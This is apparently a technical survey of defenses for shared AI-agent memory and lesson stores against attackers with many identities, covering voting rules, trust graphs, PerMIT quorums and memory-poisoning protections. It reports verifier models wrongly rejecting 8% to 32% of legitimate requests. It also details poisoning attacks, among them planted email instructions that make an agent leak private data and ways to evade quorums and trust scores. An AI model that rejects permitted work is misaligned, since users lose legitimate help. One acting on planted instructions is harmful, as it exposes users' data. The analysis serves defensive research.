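Suppose a store has two competing fixes, A and B. Under majority rule, a member who prefers A and faces two votes for B can open two more accounts and win three to two. The unanimity rule prevents this by adopting a fix only if everyone votes for it and flipping a coin otherwise. A member who prefers A may need one vote to settle the matter when nobody has voted for B, or to force a coin flip when only B has votes, but a second vote never changes the result.

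The drawback is that the rule also flips a coin when the vote is 100 to one. In the payroll case, an attacker with one account would get the harmful fix adopted half the time, despite the five honest endorsements. Using six accounts would not improve the attacker's chances.

Conitzer and Yokoo report that no false-name-proof rule comes closer to majority rule. Let P(a, b) be the probability that fix A wins with a votes against b for fix B, where a and b are both at least one. A second vote from someone who has already voted for A must not help A, so P(a + 1, b) can't be higher than P(a, b). But the rule can't distinguish that vote from a new supporter's first vote, which shouldn't hurt A, so P(a + 1, b) can't be lower either. The probability therefore doesn't depend on a, and by the same reasoning it doesn't depend on b. If the rule treats both fixes alike, the probability must be one half.

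With more than two options, the best rule picks two at random without looking at the votes and applies the unanimity rule to those. If ten fixes were competing, the right one would be left out 80% of the time. A store's operator could use these rules without knowing anything about its members, but would learn almost nothing from the results.

### When an extra name has a price

The argument assumes that identities are free. If they cost something, a rule can let the number of votes affect the result without rewarding extra identities, as long as an extra vote is worth less to the voter than an identity costs. In Conitzer and Yokoo's example, the leading option's chance of winning is 50% plus one percentage point for each vote of its lead. An extra vote is then worth at most 1% of the value of winning, so nobody gains by buying an identity that costs more than that.

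More generally, if an identity costs p and winning is worth G to the attacker, each vote can add at most p/G to its side's probability of winning. Suppose the payroll fix has five honest votes and no opposition yet, and a win would earn the attacker $50. At 26 cents for an American phone verification, each vote adds at most 0.52 percentage points, so the honest fix would win only 52.6% of the time. A certain win would take a lead of 97 votes. At $4.93 for a Japanese verification, the same five votes would give the fix a 99.3% chance of winning.

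The store's operator would have to know the price of an identity and how much the attacker could gain. If the attacker could reuse each identity on 100 lessons, each vote could safely move the probability only a hundredth as far.

A store could also check only some identities, after the vote. Conitzer and Yokoo describe a version for majority votes. If the losing side has b votes, the store asks b + 1 of the winning side's voters to prove who they are, removes those who don't respond, and starts again with the remaining votes. One person can prove only one identity, so extra ones don't help.

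In the payroll vote, the store would check the identity behind all six of the attacker's accounts. Five would drop out of the count, leaving the honest fix ahead five to one, and the store would then check two of the fix's endorsers. That makes eight checks for 11 votes, but a vote of 3,000 to five would need only six checks. Members need a way to prove their identity on request, such as a personhood credential, and an honest member who ignores the request loses their vote. An attacker could still pay real people to respond.

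### Square roots and other soft counts

Another idea is to count every endorsement but give additional ones from the same group less weight. Under square-root weighting, an organization with n endorsing agents has a weight of √n, so 100 agents count as 10. This discount can be too small for large groups whose agents share mistakes. If the correlation between the agents' errors is about 0.09, 100 agents are worth about 10 independent voices, which matches their square-root weight, but 10,000 agents are worth only 11 and would get a weight of 100.

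The larger problem is that an operator can split the group. If 100 agents are divided equally among k organizations, their total weight is

k√(100/k) = 10√k.

| Organizations | Agents in each | Total weight | Registration fees for the extra organizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | £0 |
| 4 | 25 | 20 | £150 |
| 25 | 4 | 50 | £1,200 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | £4,950 |

The operator can double its weight for £150. If the store groups agents by account instead, the operator can regain its full 100 votes by buying 99 extra American phone verifications for about $26.

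A different curve wouldn't help. Let f(n) be the weight of a group of n agents. Splitting the group into single agents gives a total weight of n × f(1), so splitting gains nothing only if f(n) is at least n × f(1). Starting more agents gains nothing only if f(n) is no more than f(1). For a group of two or more, both conditions can hold only if a single agent has no weight. Nested caps have the same limitation. Soft counts can reduce the advantage of size among organizations the store has already verified, but the store needs another way to stop one party from creating more groups.

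### Trust that starts from someone the store knows

Rules can also use the connections between identities. A trust graph records which members trust which others, and a reputation system turns those links into scores. Google's PageRank, for example, gives a web page a high score if other pages with high scores link to it.

Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that such systems can't be Sybil-proof if they are symmetric. Traupman explains that a symmetric system's scores stay the same when the members are relabeled, so they depend only on the pattern of links. An attacker can copy the whole graph by creating one false identity for each member and linking them in the same pattern. The most trusted honest member then has a double under the attacker's control, and a symmetric system has to give both the same score. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, gives a stronger version of the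 theorem, in which one extra identity is enough to defeat any symmetric ranking.

A counting rule can avoid this problem by treating one member differently. The store's operator picks a trusted member as the starting point and sets a capacity for each link, which limits how much trust it can carry. A member's score is the most trust that can flow to them from the trusted member. A copied graph gets nothing because no link leads into it. If honest members do trust the attacker, any trust that reaches the false identities has to come through those members' links, so no false identity can score higher than the total flowing in. Loiseau notes that this protects the score but not the ranking. An attacker can still overtake a rival by withdrawing trust that was flowing to the rival through the attacker's account.

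Even a Sybil-proof score isn't enough for counting endorsements. *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) points out that, under two such systems, false identities can have scores almost as good as the attacker's real account, so a thousand of them can all vote.

SumUp sends votes through the graph of links between members. Each vote needs a path between the voter and a trusted member, the vote collector, and uses up one unit of capacity on every link along that path. If each link has a capacity of one and only three links lead from honest members to the attacker's accounts, the attacker gets at most three votes, whether the attacker has six accounts or 6,000.

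If every link had a capacity of one, a collector who trusted ten people could never receive more than ten votes, even if many more honest members voted. SumUp therefore adds capacity to links near the collector. The collector hands out tickets, and each member who receives some keeps one and passes the rest outward in equal shares. Links that carry tickets get extra capacity. With six tickets and two contacts, the collector gives each contact three, and each contact keeps one and passes on two. Links beyond the point where the tickets run out have a capacity of one.

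The number of tickets starts small (100 in the tests) and doubles whenever the votes collected exceed half that number. The widened area therefore stays small compared with the whole network, and an attacker is unlikely to be inside it. In a store of 10,000 members with 100 tickets and six randomly placed links to the attacker, the chance that any of the links falls inside the area is below 6%.

Tran and colleagues tested SumUp on the social networks of YouTube and Flickr and on an artificial network, with 100 links from honest users to attackers. On average, it let through no more than 100 false votes. It also collected over 90% of honest votes when fewer than 1% of honest users voted. They then applied it to records from Digg, a site where users voted for news stories, and it found hundreds of suspicious stories among those Digg had marked as popular. After checking a sample by hand, they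 estimated that at least half of these suspicious stories showed strong evidence of a Sybil attack.

SumUp limits but does not remove the gain from extra identities. An attacker trusted by six honest members can still outvote the five payroll endorsers, and can repeat the attack on every lesson. SumUp uses feedback to counter repeated attacks. When the collector finds that a vote was malicious, it adds a penalty to every link on that vote's path and eventually cuts the links with the highest penalties. The attacker then has to win somebody's trust again, which is harder than opening an account.

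To use SumUp, a lesson store would need a graph whose links take real effort to get. People who share programming advice mostly don't know one another, so an honest freelancer might have no links. Links between GitHub accounts may be too easy to get, since people who trade stars would probably trade links too. Conitzer and Yokoo describe a stricter defense that refuses any account connected to the trusted ones only through a few others. It blocks small groups of conspirators, but it would also block a newcomer who knows only one member.

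### Influence that an identity has to earn

A store doesn't need a trust graph if it gives influence to accounts that have been right before. Resnick and Sami describe a method for this, called the influence limiter, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008). They designed it for systems that recommend films or articles, but the steps also apply to a lesson store.

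Suppose the store estimates a 50% chance that a lesson works, and one account's endorsement raises the estimate to 60%. A trusted user later tests the lesson. If it works, the endorsement reduced the estimate's error, and the account earns credit for the improvement. If it fails, the account loses credit. On the next lesson, the limiter restricts the account's influence so that it can do no more harm than its accumulated credit plus a small starting allowance, c/n. The store's operator sets c, the total damage to tolerate, and n, the number of false identities to withstand. Each identity can do at most c/n of net damage, so n identities can do at most c.

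An account that endorses a lesson after the estimate is already close to the truth barely changes it, and so earns little. Repeating what everyone already knows is therefore a poor way to build up a record.

An honest newcomer starts with the same tiny allowance as a Sybil. Suppose an account with full influence could do one unit of damage, and an honest endorsement at full influence removes 0.1 units of error. An account with an allowance of R has a fraction R of full influence, so each honest endorsement earns it 0.1R and increases its allowance by 10%. With c set to 1 and n to 1,000, the account starts with an allowance of 0.001 and needs 73 scored endorsements to reach full influence. If the rule had to withstand a million false identities, the account would need 145 endorsements.

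Preparing for a thousand times as many Sybils therefore only doubles the wait. Resnick and Sami proved that the information the limiter discards from each honest rater grows at most in proportion to log(n/c), and that no other method can do fundamentally better in the worst case. Until a rater has a long record, nobody can reliably tell whether they are informed or guessing at random, so the system has to restrict both kinds of rater. A system built to withstand unlimited Sybils would therefore have to discard everything honest raters contribute.

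DSybil, a recommendation system by Yu, Shi and colleagues (2009), can withstand an unlimited number of Sybils over time. This is compatible with Resnick and Sami's result because DSybil relies on the typical pattern in which some honest users vote far more than others, while Resnick and Sami assume nothing about how many raters are honest. Very active members could similarly help a lesson store on popular subjects, but they probably never encountered the payroll bug.

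The wait is a serious problem for obscure lessons. A member who endorses 20 lessons a year would take more than three and a half years to reach 73, even if somebody tested every one. Five honest members with short records could do very little to support the payroll lesson, just as six new Sybils could do very little to damage it.

The limiter also measures damage as error in the store's estimates, not as harm to users. An attacker could earn credit on dozens of harmless lessons and use it all to promote one that leaks passwords. To account for this, the store would have to count mistakes about dangerous lessons more heavily. Resnick and Sami acknowledge that their measure covers only an endorsement's immediate effect, so it leaves out any later raters the endorsement misleads.

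To run the limiter, a store has to record the order of endorsements and the estimate before and after each one, which is easy. It also needs trustworthy results for enough lessons to score its members. Those results are hard to get, though automatic tests could supply some of them.

### Agreement between raters who usually disagree

The social network X uses Community Notes to add corrections and context to posts. Volunteers write the notes and rate one another's. A note is shown only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful, so a note that only one political side finds helpful stays hidden even if it has many supporters.

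The core of X's published algorithm predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ.

Here μ is the overall average, iᵤ is how generous the rater is, fᵤ is the rater's viewpoint, and fₙ is the note's slant. The algorithm works out all of these from the ratings, so nobody has to label users as left or right. If a note is popular only with people who share its slant, the last term explains its ratings. The remaining term, iₙ, is the helpfulness that viewpoint doesn't explain, and X displays the note if iₙ is high enough.

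A simplified version shows how the rule handles Sybils. It has two camps, with viewpoints of 1 and −1, and all raters are equally generous. The best fit then sets the note's score, μ + iₙ, halfway between the two camps' average ratings, however large each camp is. Suppose ten honest raters in each camp rate a misleading note 0, and the attacker's 100 accounts rate it 1.

| The attacker's accounts | Average in camp A | Average in camp B | Average of all ratings | Halfway score |
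|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 in camp A | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| 50 in each camp | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The rule works well against accounts that all behave alike. If the honest raters in camp B are united, a million accounts in camp A can't push the score above 0.5. But if the attacker splits the accounts between the camps, the rule gives no more protection than a plain average.

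An attacker can easily make false accounts appear to disagree. Before the attack, half the accounts rate old notes as camp A would and the other half as camp B would. The attacker loses nothing by this because it doesn't care about those notes. X also filters out raters whose ratings often conflict with the final outcomes, but the accounts can agree with the outcome on notes where both camps agree. The influence limiter at least requires an account to be right before it gains influence. Under X's rule, two false accounts only have to be wrong about different things. X has also required contributors to have a verified phone number and an account at least six months old, and these checks probably matter more than the formula against a careful attacker.

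In a lesson store, the rule has an earlier problem, because it needs a lasting division among honest members. When honest programmers disagree about a fix, it's often because they use different versions or operating systems. A correct lesson that works only on Windows would score badly for lack of support from Linux users, even though it only needs a label. The rule might suit lessons about preferences, such as whether to use a paid payroll service or a free tool. Even then, identifying a member's viewpoint would take many ratings from that member, and most members rate very little.

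### Credit for clusters instead of accounts

Stores that reward contributors need a way to value each one's lessons. The Shapley value, a standard method from game theory, is the average amount a contributor adds on joining, taken over every possible order in which the contributors could join.

Suppose two members each have a lesson, and the lessons are useful only together. Each member gets half the credit. If one of them splits a lesson into two parts under two accounts, and all three parts are necessary, each account gets a third. The member who split now gets two-thirds. In general, if n contributors are all necessary and one splits into k accounts, that contributor's credit is multiplied by

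nk/(n + k − 1),

which is greater than 1 whenever n and k are both at least 2.

Burnat and Davidson (2026) used this example in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* to prove that no method can both give every reported account its exact Shapley value and be false-name-proof. Dividing the credit differently afterward wouldn't fix this, because splitting into several accounts has already changed the set of contributors and what each one appears to add. Some related formulas do better, such as the Banzhaf value, which gives every possible group of other contributors equal weight. Under it, splitting into three accounts in the two-member example would cut the contributor's credit by a quarter. But Banzhaf credits don't necessarily add up to the total value.

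Giving credit to lessons instead of accounts would stop this kind of splitting, but it would also reward members for holding lessons back. In Conitzer and Yokoo's example, A and B are interchangeable, and either one is useful only with C. A member who owns both A and B gets a sixth of the credit for each, or a third in total. If that member hides A, B becomes necessary and the member gets half.

Burnat and Davidson studied payments for training data. They first link any two items that evidence suggests are the same, such as exact copies, near-copies or items from the same recorded source. Items connected by a chain of links form a cluster, and one representative or a fixed total weight replaces all the copies in it. They then calculate the Shapley value, or another formula from the same family (the semivalues), for the clusters instead of the accounts, and divide each cluster's credit among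 the accounts in it.

Extra accounts gain nothing if they leave the clusters and their representatives unchanged and together receive the same share of each cluster as one account would. In a simulated market with eight data providers, one provider spread copies of its data over several accounts. It earned 1.74 times its honest pay under ordinary Shapley payments, but 0.96 times with clusters. When the provider instead divided its data among three accounts without copying anything, clusters built from similarity or recorded sources didn't help. It earned 1.61 times its honest pay with them and 1.60 times without. Only a version given each account's true owner removed the gain.

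Clustering can also do harm by merging honest parties. Burnat and Davidson started from correct clusters and added random false links between different providers. They divided each cluster's credit equally among its accounts.

| Chance of adding each possible false link | Attacker's pay, relative to its honest pay |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.96 |
| 5% | 1.20 |
| 10% | 1.43 |
| 20% | 1.89 |
| 40% | 2.46 |

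Without any clusters, the attacker's total pay was 1.71 times what it would have earned honestly, so at a rate of 20% the clustering was already worse than no defense. The 2.46 is the same ratio, not a measure of what honest providers lost. A separate measure of how far payments strayed from the correct ones rose from 0.015 to 0.32. The 40% is the chance of each individual link, not the share of providers merged by mistake. Because links form chains, that rate probably put nearly everyone in one cluster. Equal sharing then pays every account the same amount, which in a similar test multiplied the attacker's pay by 2.39.

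Dividing credit by the number of distinct items each account contributed reduced the harm. At a false-link rate of 20%, the gain fell from 1.80 to 1.38 in a repeat of the test. Dividing credit this way requires a rule for who owns an item that several accounts submitted.

The rule also depends on a well-chosen threshold for how similar two texts must be to count as the same. On film reviews, thresholds from 0.78 to 0.90 removed the gain almost completely. A threshold of 0.50 merged too many honest providers and gave a gain of 2.02, while 0.95 missed the copies and gave 1.92, about the same as no defense. These near-copies were made by adding random noise to vectors, so they may be easier to catch than reworded text. Lessons may have no safe threshold, because honest reports can be more alike than an attacker's paraphrases.

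Suppose the store correctly puts the five honest payroll lessons in one cluster and divides the credit equally. An attacker who rewords the correct fix and submits it gets a sixth of the credit with one account and 6/11, or about 55%, with six. To prevent this, the store would need to know which accounts have the same owner, or who found the fix first. It would also have to measure what each lesson is worth, by having agents attempt the same tasks with different sets of lessons and comparing the results.

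## What does a quorum of endorsers guarantee against an attacker with many identities?

A lesson store can keep each new lesson on probation until a set number of identities, called a quorum, have endorsed it. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), at Stony Brook University and Amazon, designed *PerMIT* to protect what agents remember, including lessons that agents share. They calculated how much protection a quorum gives when an attacker controls some of the identities and honest reviewers sometimes miss a bad lesson.

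### How PerMIT promotes a lesson

PerMIT shows the agent a placeholder instead of text from web pages, files and tools until someone approves the text. When the agent tries to pass the hidden text to a tool, such as one that sends email, a confirmation screen shows the exact text, its source and the tool that would receive it. The user accepts or rejects the text, or a second language model does so on the user's behalf.

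If the text is a shared lesson, accepting it also endorses it for other members. Once a lesson has N endorsements for a particular tool, the store promotes it, and everyone's agents can use it with that tool without asking. Jiang and colleagues set N to 10 in their main tests. Promotion takes effect only after a fixed waiting period, so members have time to object even if ten endorsements arrive quickly.

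Each identity can endorse a lesson only once. Accepting it again a year later, or for a different tool, does not count as a second endorsement. A later rejection still takes effect, so a member who was fooled into endorsing a lesson can report the problem.

A single rejection stops the promotion. The lesson stays visible with a warning, and members can still use it if they check it themselves. A dispute panel then decides whether promotion can continue. The panel consists of the next members who want to use the lesson, provided they haven't judged it before and meet a stricter identity standard than ordinary endorsers. In the main tests, the panel cast up to 31 votes. Twenty acceptances cleared the lesson, and 12 rejections removed it from the shared store. The panel must reach one of those totals by the 31st vote, because 19 acceptances and 11 rejections make only 30.

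### The chance that honest endorsers all miss the problem

Let q be the chance that an honest reviewer catches a poisoned lesson, and f the number of identities the attacker controls. Let k be the size of the panel, m the number of acceptances that clear a lesson, and j the number of the attacker's identities that qualify for the panel. The chance that the store promotes a poisoned lesson in one attempt is then at most

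(1 − q)^(N − f) + P[Bin(k − j, 1 − q) ≥ m − j].

Bin(n, p) is the number of successes in n independent tries that each succeed with probability p. Jiang and colleagues let the catch rate differ between endorsers and panel members, but one q is enough to show how the formula works. They proved this bound by hand, but their computer-checked proofs cover the part of PerMIT that protects a single user.

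The first term covers a lesson that nobody rejects. The attacker's identities supply f endorsements, so at least N − f must come from honest members. One rejection would stop the promotion, so all of those members have to miss the problem. With a quorum of ten and two attacker identities, that means eight honest members. If each has a 70% chance of catching the problem, the probability that all eight miss it is 0.3⁸, or about 0.00007.

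The table shows how quickly this protection disappears. The last column gives the second term for a 31-vote panel, assuming all the attacker's identities qualify for the panel.

| Attacker's identities | Honest endorsements needed | First term | Second term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.00007 | 0.0003 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.07 |

Every extra identity multiplies the first term by 1/(1 − q), about 3.3 here, so the attacker still gains from extra identities under a quorum. With ten identities, the attacker no longer needs anyone else. An honest member might still find the lesson during the waiting period and reject it, but the attacker can choose a subject that few people search for.

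The store could raise the quorum. To keep the first term at 0.00007, N has to be f + 8, so withstanding 1,000 false identities would take 1,008 endorsements. Obscure lessons can't get that many. Only five members ran into the payroll bug, so their fix would fail even a quorum of ten. If the store lowered the quorum to five, the attacker's six identities could promote the harmful fix by themselves.

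### Why f counts every identity the attacker has ever had

Endorsements stay on record, so an attacker doesn't have to control all the identities at the same time. Suppose the attacker steals two accounts each quarter and loses them when their owners change the passwords. The attacker never has more than two at once, but by the end of the year eight accounts have endorsed the same poisoned lesson. Setting f = 2 would give 0.00007 for the first term, but the correct value, with f = 8, is 0.3², or 0.09.

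Jiang and colleagues therefore define f as the number of identities the attacker controls at any point in the system's life. A store can lower the effective number by canceling endorsements from accounts known to be stolen. But its records don't show how many thefts went undetected, so f has to be an assumption backed by some outside limit on identities.

PerMIT assumes that a trusted service provides that limit by checking who may join and restricting how many identities any party can get. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that if identities are free or anyone can get more of them, f has no finite value and the guarantee for shared lessons no longer applies. Phone verifications are so cheap that a phone check would be a weak basis for assuming f is below ten.

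### What happens after someone objects

Without a rule for objections, an attacker could show the poisoned lesson to more readers until enough of them endorsed it. If each honest reader has a 30% chance of accepting it, the attacker needs about 27 readers on average to get the eight honest endorsements. Rejections would delay promotion but not prevent it. In simulations without a dispute rule, promotion became almost certain as the number of readers grew.

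Stopping promotion after one rejection solves this problem but also blocks good lessons that honest reviewers reject by mistake. The panel gives rejected lessons a second chance, including poisoned ones. The formula's second term is the probability that a panel clears a poisoned lesson.

If one of the attacker's identities is on a 31-vote panel, 19 of the other 30 members have to accept the poisoned lesson. With a catch rate of 60%, 12 of the 30 would accept it on average, and the chance of 19 or more is 0.83%. The quorum size N doesn't appear in the second term, so a larger quorum can't bring the total bound below 0.83%. Raising the quorum from 3 to 14 cut the total bound from about 61% to 1% when reviewers caught 40% of poisoned lessons at the first stage and 60% on the panel.

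The panel could require more acceptances, but it would then remove more good lessons. If honest members accept a good lesson 90% of the time, the chance of wrongly removing it under the 20-vote requirement is about 0.009%.

The panel can also fail if penalties for false objections silence too many honest members. PerMIT suspends an identity's right to object if other members repeatedly overrule its objections. An attacker could then show a poisoned lesson only to suspended members, who could accept it but not stop it. To prevent this, the store counts an endorsement toward the quorum only if the member currently has the right to object.

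### The bound applies to one attempt at a time

An attacker can use the same identities to try again with another lesson. Suppose each attempt has at most a 0.896% chance of success, and the attacker has two identities that may each submit five lessons a month. Under Jiang and colleagues' counting rule, the attacker gets at most 20 attempts a month, so the chance that at least one succeeds is at most 17.9%. Over six months, the upper bound on that chance exceeds 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything.

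Retrying the same text gets harder because each honest member's first recorded decision on it is final for endorsement. Each attempt therefore needs a new group of honest members to make the mistake. But PerMIT compares exact text, so changing one word creates a new lesson that everyone can endorse again. The submission limit slows these retries, and removing a poisoned lesson counts against its submitter, but neither measure makes unlimited attempts safe.

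### What a cap on each pool adds

PerMIT also sorts members into identity pools, for example by organization, and requires endorsements from at least D pools. It counts at most N/D endorsements (rounded up) from any one pool and applies a similar cap to panel votes.

Suppose an attacker has 100 identities in one pool, all of which qualify for the panel. Without pools, they could fill a quorum of ten. The next table applies the reasoning behind the bound to the number of votes that count, again with a catch rate of 70%. The formal theorem doesn't account for the caps, so it gives no guarantee when f is 100.

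| Minimum pools, D | Endorsements counted from one pool | First term | Panel votes from one pool | Second term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 31 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.002 | 16 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.00007 | 7 | 0.01 |

With a cap of two endorsements per pool, 100 identities in one pool count for no more than two at the endorsement stage. Jiang and colleagues used D = 2 in their simulations, which allows five endorsements from each pool. That setting seems too loose for the panel. The attacker could cast 16 of the 20 acceptances needed and would have to fool only four of the 15 honest members. The same identities could also remove any good lesson under dispute, since removal takes only 12 rejections. This situation did not arise in the simulations because Jiang and colleagues assumed that only one attacker identity qualified for the panel.

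The caps don't help if the attacker spreads identities across pools. With D = 5, ten identities can fill the quorum if two are in each of five pools. If each registered company gets its own pool, the attacker needs five shell companies, which cost £250 in total to register in Britain.

Even with pools, the attacker can choose whom to target, so the reviewers who see a lesson aren't a representative sample, and q has to be the catch rate of the most gullible honest members the attacker can reach. If those members catch only 10% of poisoned lessons, the chance that eight of them all miss one is 0.9⁸, or 43%. Jiang and colleagues explain that pool caps force the attacker to find gullible members in several groups instead of one. That makes the search harder, but it doesn't raise q to the average for all members.

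PerMIT counts the first endorsements to arrive from each pool instead of dividing the pool's allowance among all its endorsements, so a thief with stolen accounts could use up a bank's votes by endorsing early.

### Five billion simulated attempts

Jiang and colleagues simulated five billion attempts to promote a poisoned lesson. In the main setting, the quorum was ten, reviewers caught 60% of poisoned lessons, and the attacker had two identities, one of which qualified for the panel. These values gave a bound of 0.896%, with 0.066 percentage points from the first term and 0.830 from the second.

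None of nine attack strategies exceeded the bound. The strategies included rejecting one's own lesson to get it before a panel, and showing it to a few chosen members and then stopping. Stopping early worked much better than showing the lesson to as many members as possible, because once the attacker has enough endorsements, each extra reader only adds a chance of rejection. When both kinds of attacker could reach 12 honest members, the one who reacted to results and stopped succeeded 43 times as often.

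Jiang and colleagues chose the simulated reviewers' catch rates, and the reviewers made random decisions at those rates. The simulation is therefore good evidence that the protocol behaves as the mathematics predicts, but it doesn't show that real reviewers would catch 60% of poisoned lessons.

A separate test used real language models as verifiers for a single user's agent. The attacker planted instructions in an email so that the agent would later send the user's private data to the attacker. When PerMIT approved every request automatically, only 0% to 10% of attacks succeeded, depending on the agent's model. None succeeded when a model checked each request, but the low baseline left the verifiers few attacks to stop. The verifiers also rejected 8% to 32% of legitimate requests across the four main agent models.

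### When reviewers share a blind spot

In the simulations, correlated errors among reviewers raised both the risk of promoting a poisoned lesson and the risk of removing a good one. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of poisoned lessons on average, but one in ten exploits a weakness they all share, and each reviewer has only a 10% chance of catching it. The chance that eight reviewers all miss a poisoned lesson is then about 0.1 × 0.9⁸, or 4.3%, which is about 650 times the 0.0066% for independent reviewers with the same average.

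The theorem still holds in this case because q is the minimum chance that each reviewer catches the problem, whatever earlier reviewers decided, rather than an average catch rate. If seven reviewers have accepted a poisoned lesson, it almost certainly exploits the shared weakness, and the eighth has only about a 10% chance of catching it. So q should be 0.1, and the first term gives a limit of 43%. A store that used the measured 70% average as q would badly underestimate its risk.

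Jiang and colleagues recommend reviewers who use different models and belong to different groups of users. But different models often make the same mistakes, and eight reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.4 count as only about two independent voices.

### Communities of up to 90 agents

Jiang and colleagues also had groups of 12, 24, 60 and 90 agents build a shared store without human help. The agents worked on simulated customer-service tasks for a telephone company, wrote lessons from them, and reviewed one another's lessons. In a safety test, the researchers submitted 12 lessons containing malicious instructions, and none was promoted.

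Twelve tries are few enough that, even if such lessons succeeded 22% of the time, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no successes. The test also didn't include revising the malicious lessons until one got past the reviewers, which a determined attacker would do. And the planted lessons were direct instructions to the agent, which may be easier to spot than a plausible fix that recommends a dangerous package.

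In each run, one model family (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5 or GLM-5) did all the exploring, checking and reviewing. If a malicious lesson had exploited a weakness in that model, every reviewer in the run could have missed it. The agents also all worked for the same research team, so in a real store they might well belong in a single pool.

The stores did help new agents. With lessons from the 90-agent community, the average task score rose from 0.65 to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.79 to 0.89 for Kimi K2.5. GLM-5 already scored 0.96 without lessons and hardly improved. A similar experiment with banking tasks showed no clear benefit, probably because the agents could already look up what they needed in the bank's documents.

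All three models scored lower with the promoted lessons than with the unreviewed ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 0.80 with the 48 lessons that passed review and 0.88 with all 71. The lower scores suggest that the quorum kept out useful advice, but Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether the differences were statistically significant, and nobody had poisoned the unreviewed lessons in this comparison.

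### How a good lesson gets stuck

A good lesson can fail by chance. If each honest reviewer has a 10% chance of rejecting it by mistake, the chance of ten acceptances in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. About two in three good lessons would therefore receive a rejection before their tenth endorsement. To recover, such a lesson needs 20 acceptances from members who haven't judged it before.

Small communities can't supply 20 acceptances, so in the 12-agent groups one objection froze a lesson permanently. Agents took turns, and only later agents could endorse a lesson, so only the first two agents' lessons could reach the quorum.

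An attacker can exploit this with one identity by rejecting good lessons. PerMIT allows each identity to open only one dispute about a given lesson per period. An identity faces no penalty the first time a panel overrules its objection, but it can lose the right to object if this happens repeatedly. The attacker can't delete the lesson or remove copies that members have already approved for themselves. For the payroll fix, though, a freeze would probably be permanent. New members who ran into the bug could still read the lesson and check it themselves, so the store would still be useful for suggestions.

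PerMIT reduces work mainly for popular lessons. In a simulated community of 120 users sharing 122 entries, reusing promoted lessons saved each user an average of 2.36 approvals, or 38%.

### Two trusted sources instead of ten endorsers

A store could also ignore endorsements from strangers altogether. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) proposed a rule of this kind for one agent's memory. The system labels each memory by source. A memory from an untrusted source can't cause a consequential action, such as making a payment, changing settings or sending data, unless two independent trusted sources confirm the relevant detail or the user authorizes that specific action.

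The rule is partly a response to an attack that Louck calls manufactured corroboration, in which someone plants several untrusted memories that all make the same claim. If five web pages give the same new bank account for a supplier, a system that looks for agreement might treat this as confirmation. Under Louck's rule, the pages don't count as support, however many there are. A payment to the new account could go ahead without the user's involvement only if, for example, the company's own supplier register and the bank's confirmation service both supported it.

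Labels also carry over when text is rewritten or repeated. An agent's summary of an untrusted page is untrusted, and so is an attacker's text when a trusted tool repeats it. Otherwise, an attacker could get a false claim into memory under a trustworthy label.

Louck tested the rule on eight models from six companies. No direct attack succeeded, and neither did any attack that disguised where a memory came from. With 192 trials for each kind of attack, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2%. The disguised attacks succeeded 68% of the time against each of two other defenses, one that judged memories by their content and one that assumed stored memories were clean, and 47% against a defense that tracked which memories came from which others. Louck's rule allowed every legitimate action that had enough trusted support.

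Two sources are better than one only if an attacker can't compromise both. In a further test with three models, attacks never succeeded when the attacker controlled one trusted source, but they succeeded 67% of the time with two. Requiring three sources brought the success rate back to 0%. When the two compromised sources belonged to the same administrative group, Louck's system treated them as one and stopped the attack, but only because it had a record of the connection. Two services that secretly copied the same faulty database would still look independent.

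The formal proof covers a small system with three memory slots and at most two sessions. A program checked all 3,270 states the system can reach and found no unsafe action. Louck then used the program to check that no single step could make a safe state unsafe, and argued by hand that the same reasoning works for a memory of any size.

Louck excluded memory shared between agents, so these results don't show how well the rule would protect a lesson store. In a lesson store, the rule would stop Sybil identities from gaining anything by agreeing with one another, because only a short list of trusted sources could confirm a lesson. But it would also discount agreement among honest strangers, so the five members who fixed the payroll bug would count for nothing unless the store already trusted at least two of them. For an obscure bug there may be no other trusted source, and each user would then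 have to approve the fix.

Another gap is that the rule restricts only consequential actions, so an untrusted memory can still influence an agent's answers. A store would have to decide whether following a lesson while writing code counts as a consequential action. If it doesn't, an untrusted lesson could subtly make the code less secure.

### Trust scores that start at the top

A third approach is to score each contributor's behavior. *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a memory system that gives every agent a trust score and blocks agents that score below 0.3 from writing or deleting memories. Useful and consistent contributions raise the score slightly, while contradictory or flagged ones lower it by somewhat more.

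New agents start with a score of 1.0, so a new identity is as trusted as an established one with a good record. After n earlier signals about an agent, a flagged contribution lowers its score by

0.03/(1 + 0.01n).

Under this formula, an agent that makes only bad contributions must be flagged 27 times before the system blocks it. An attacker could make 26 bad contributions, abandon the identity and start again at 1.0. This tactic would be much less useful if newcomers had to earn their influence, as they do under Friedman and Resnick's dues and the influence limiter.

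Bhardwaj tested the scores with ten agents that each performed 200 operations, using a slightly different formula that started agents at 0.667. One agent that planted false memories finished at 0.048, while the honest agents averaged 0.946. An agent that behaved well for the first half of the test and then turned malicious finished at 0.249, low enough to be blocked. None of the tests included an attacker who switched identities or used several at once.

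Louck's 68% figure doesn't fill this gap. Louck presents the content-based defense as similar to SuperLocalMemory, but the tested version didn't keep a score for each agent. It approved an action if any supporting memory looked harmless or if two memories agreed.

Starting every agent at 1.0 is more reasonable in the setting Bhardwaj had in mind. SuperLocalMemory runs on one person's computer, and that person chooses which agents to connect, so a stranger can't add a thousand of them.
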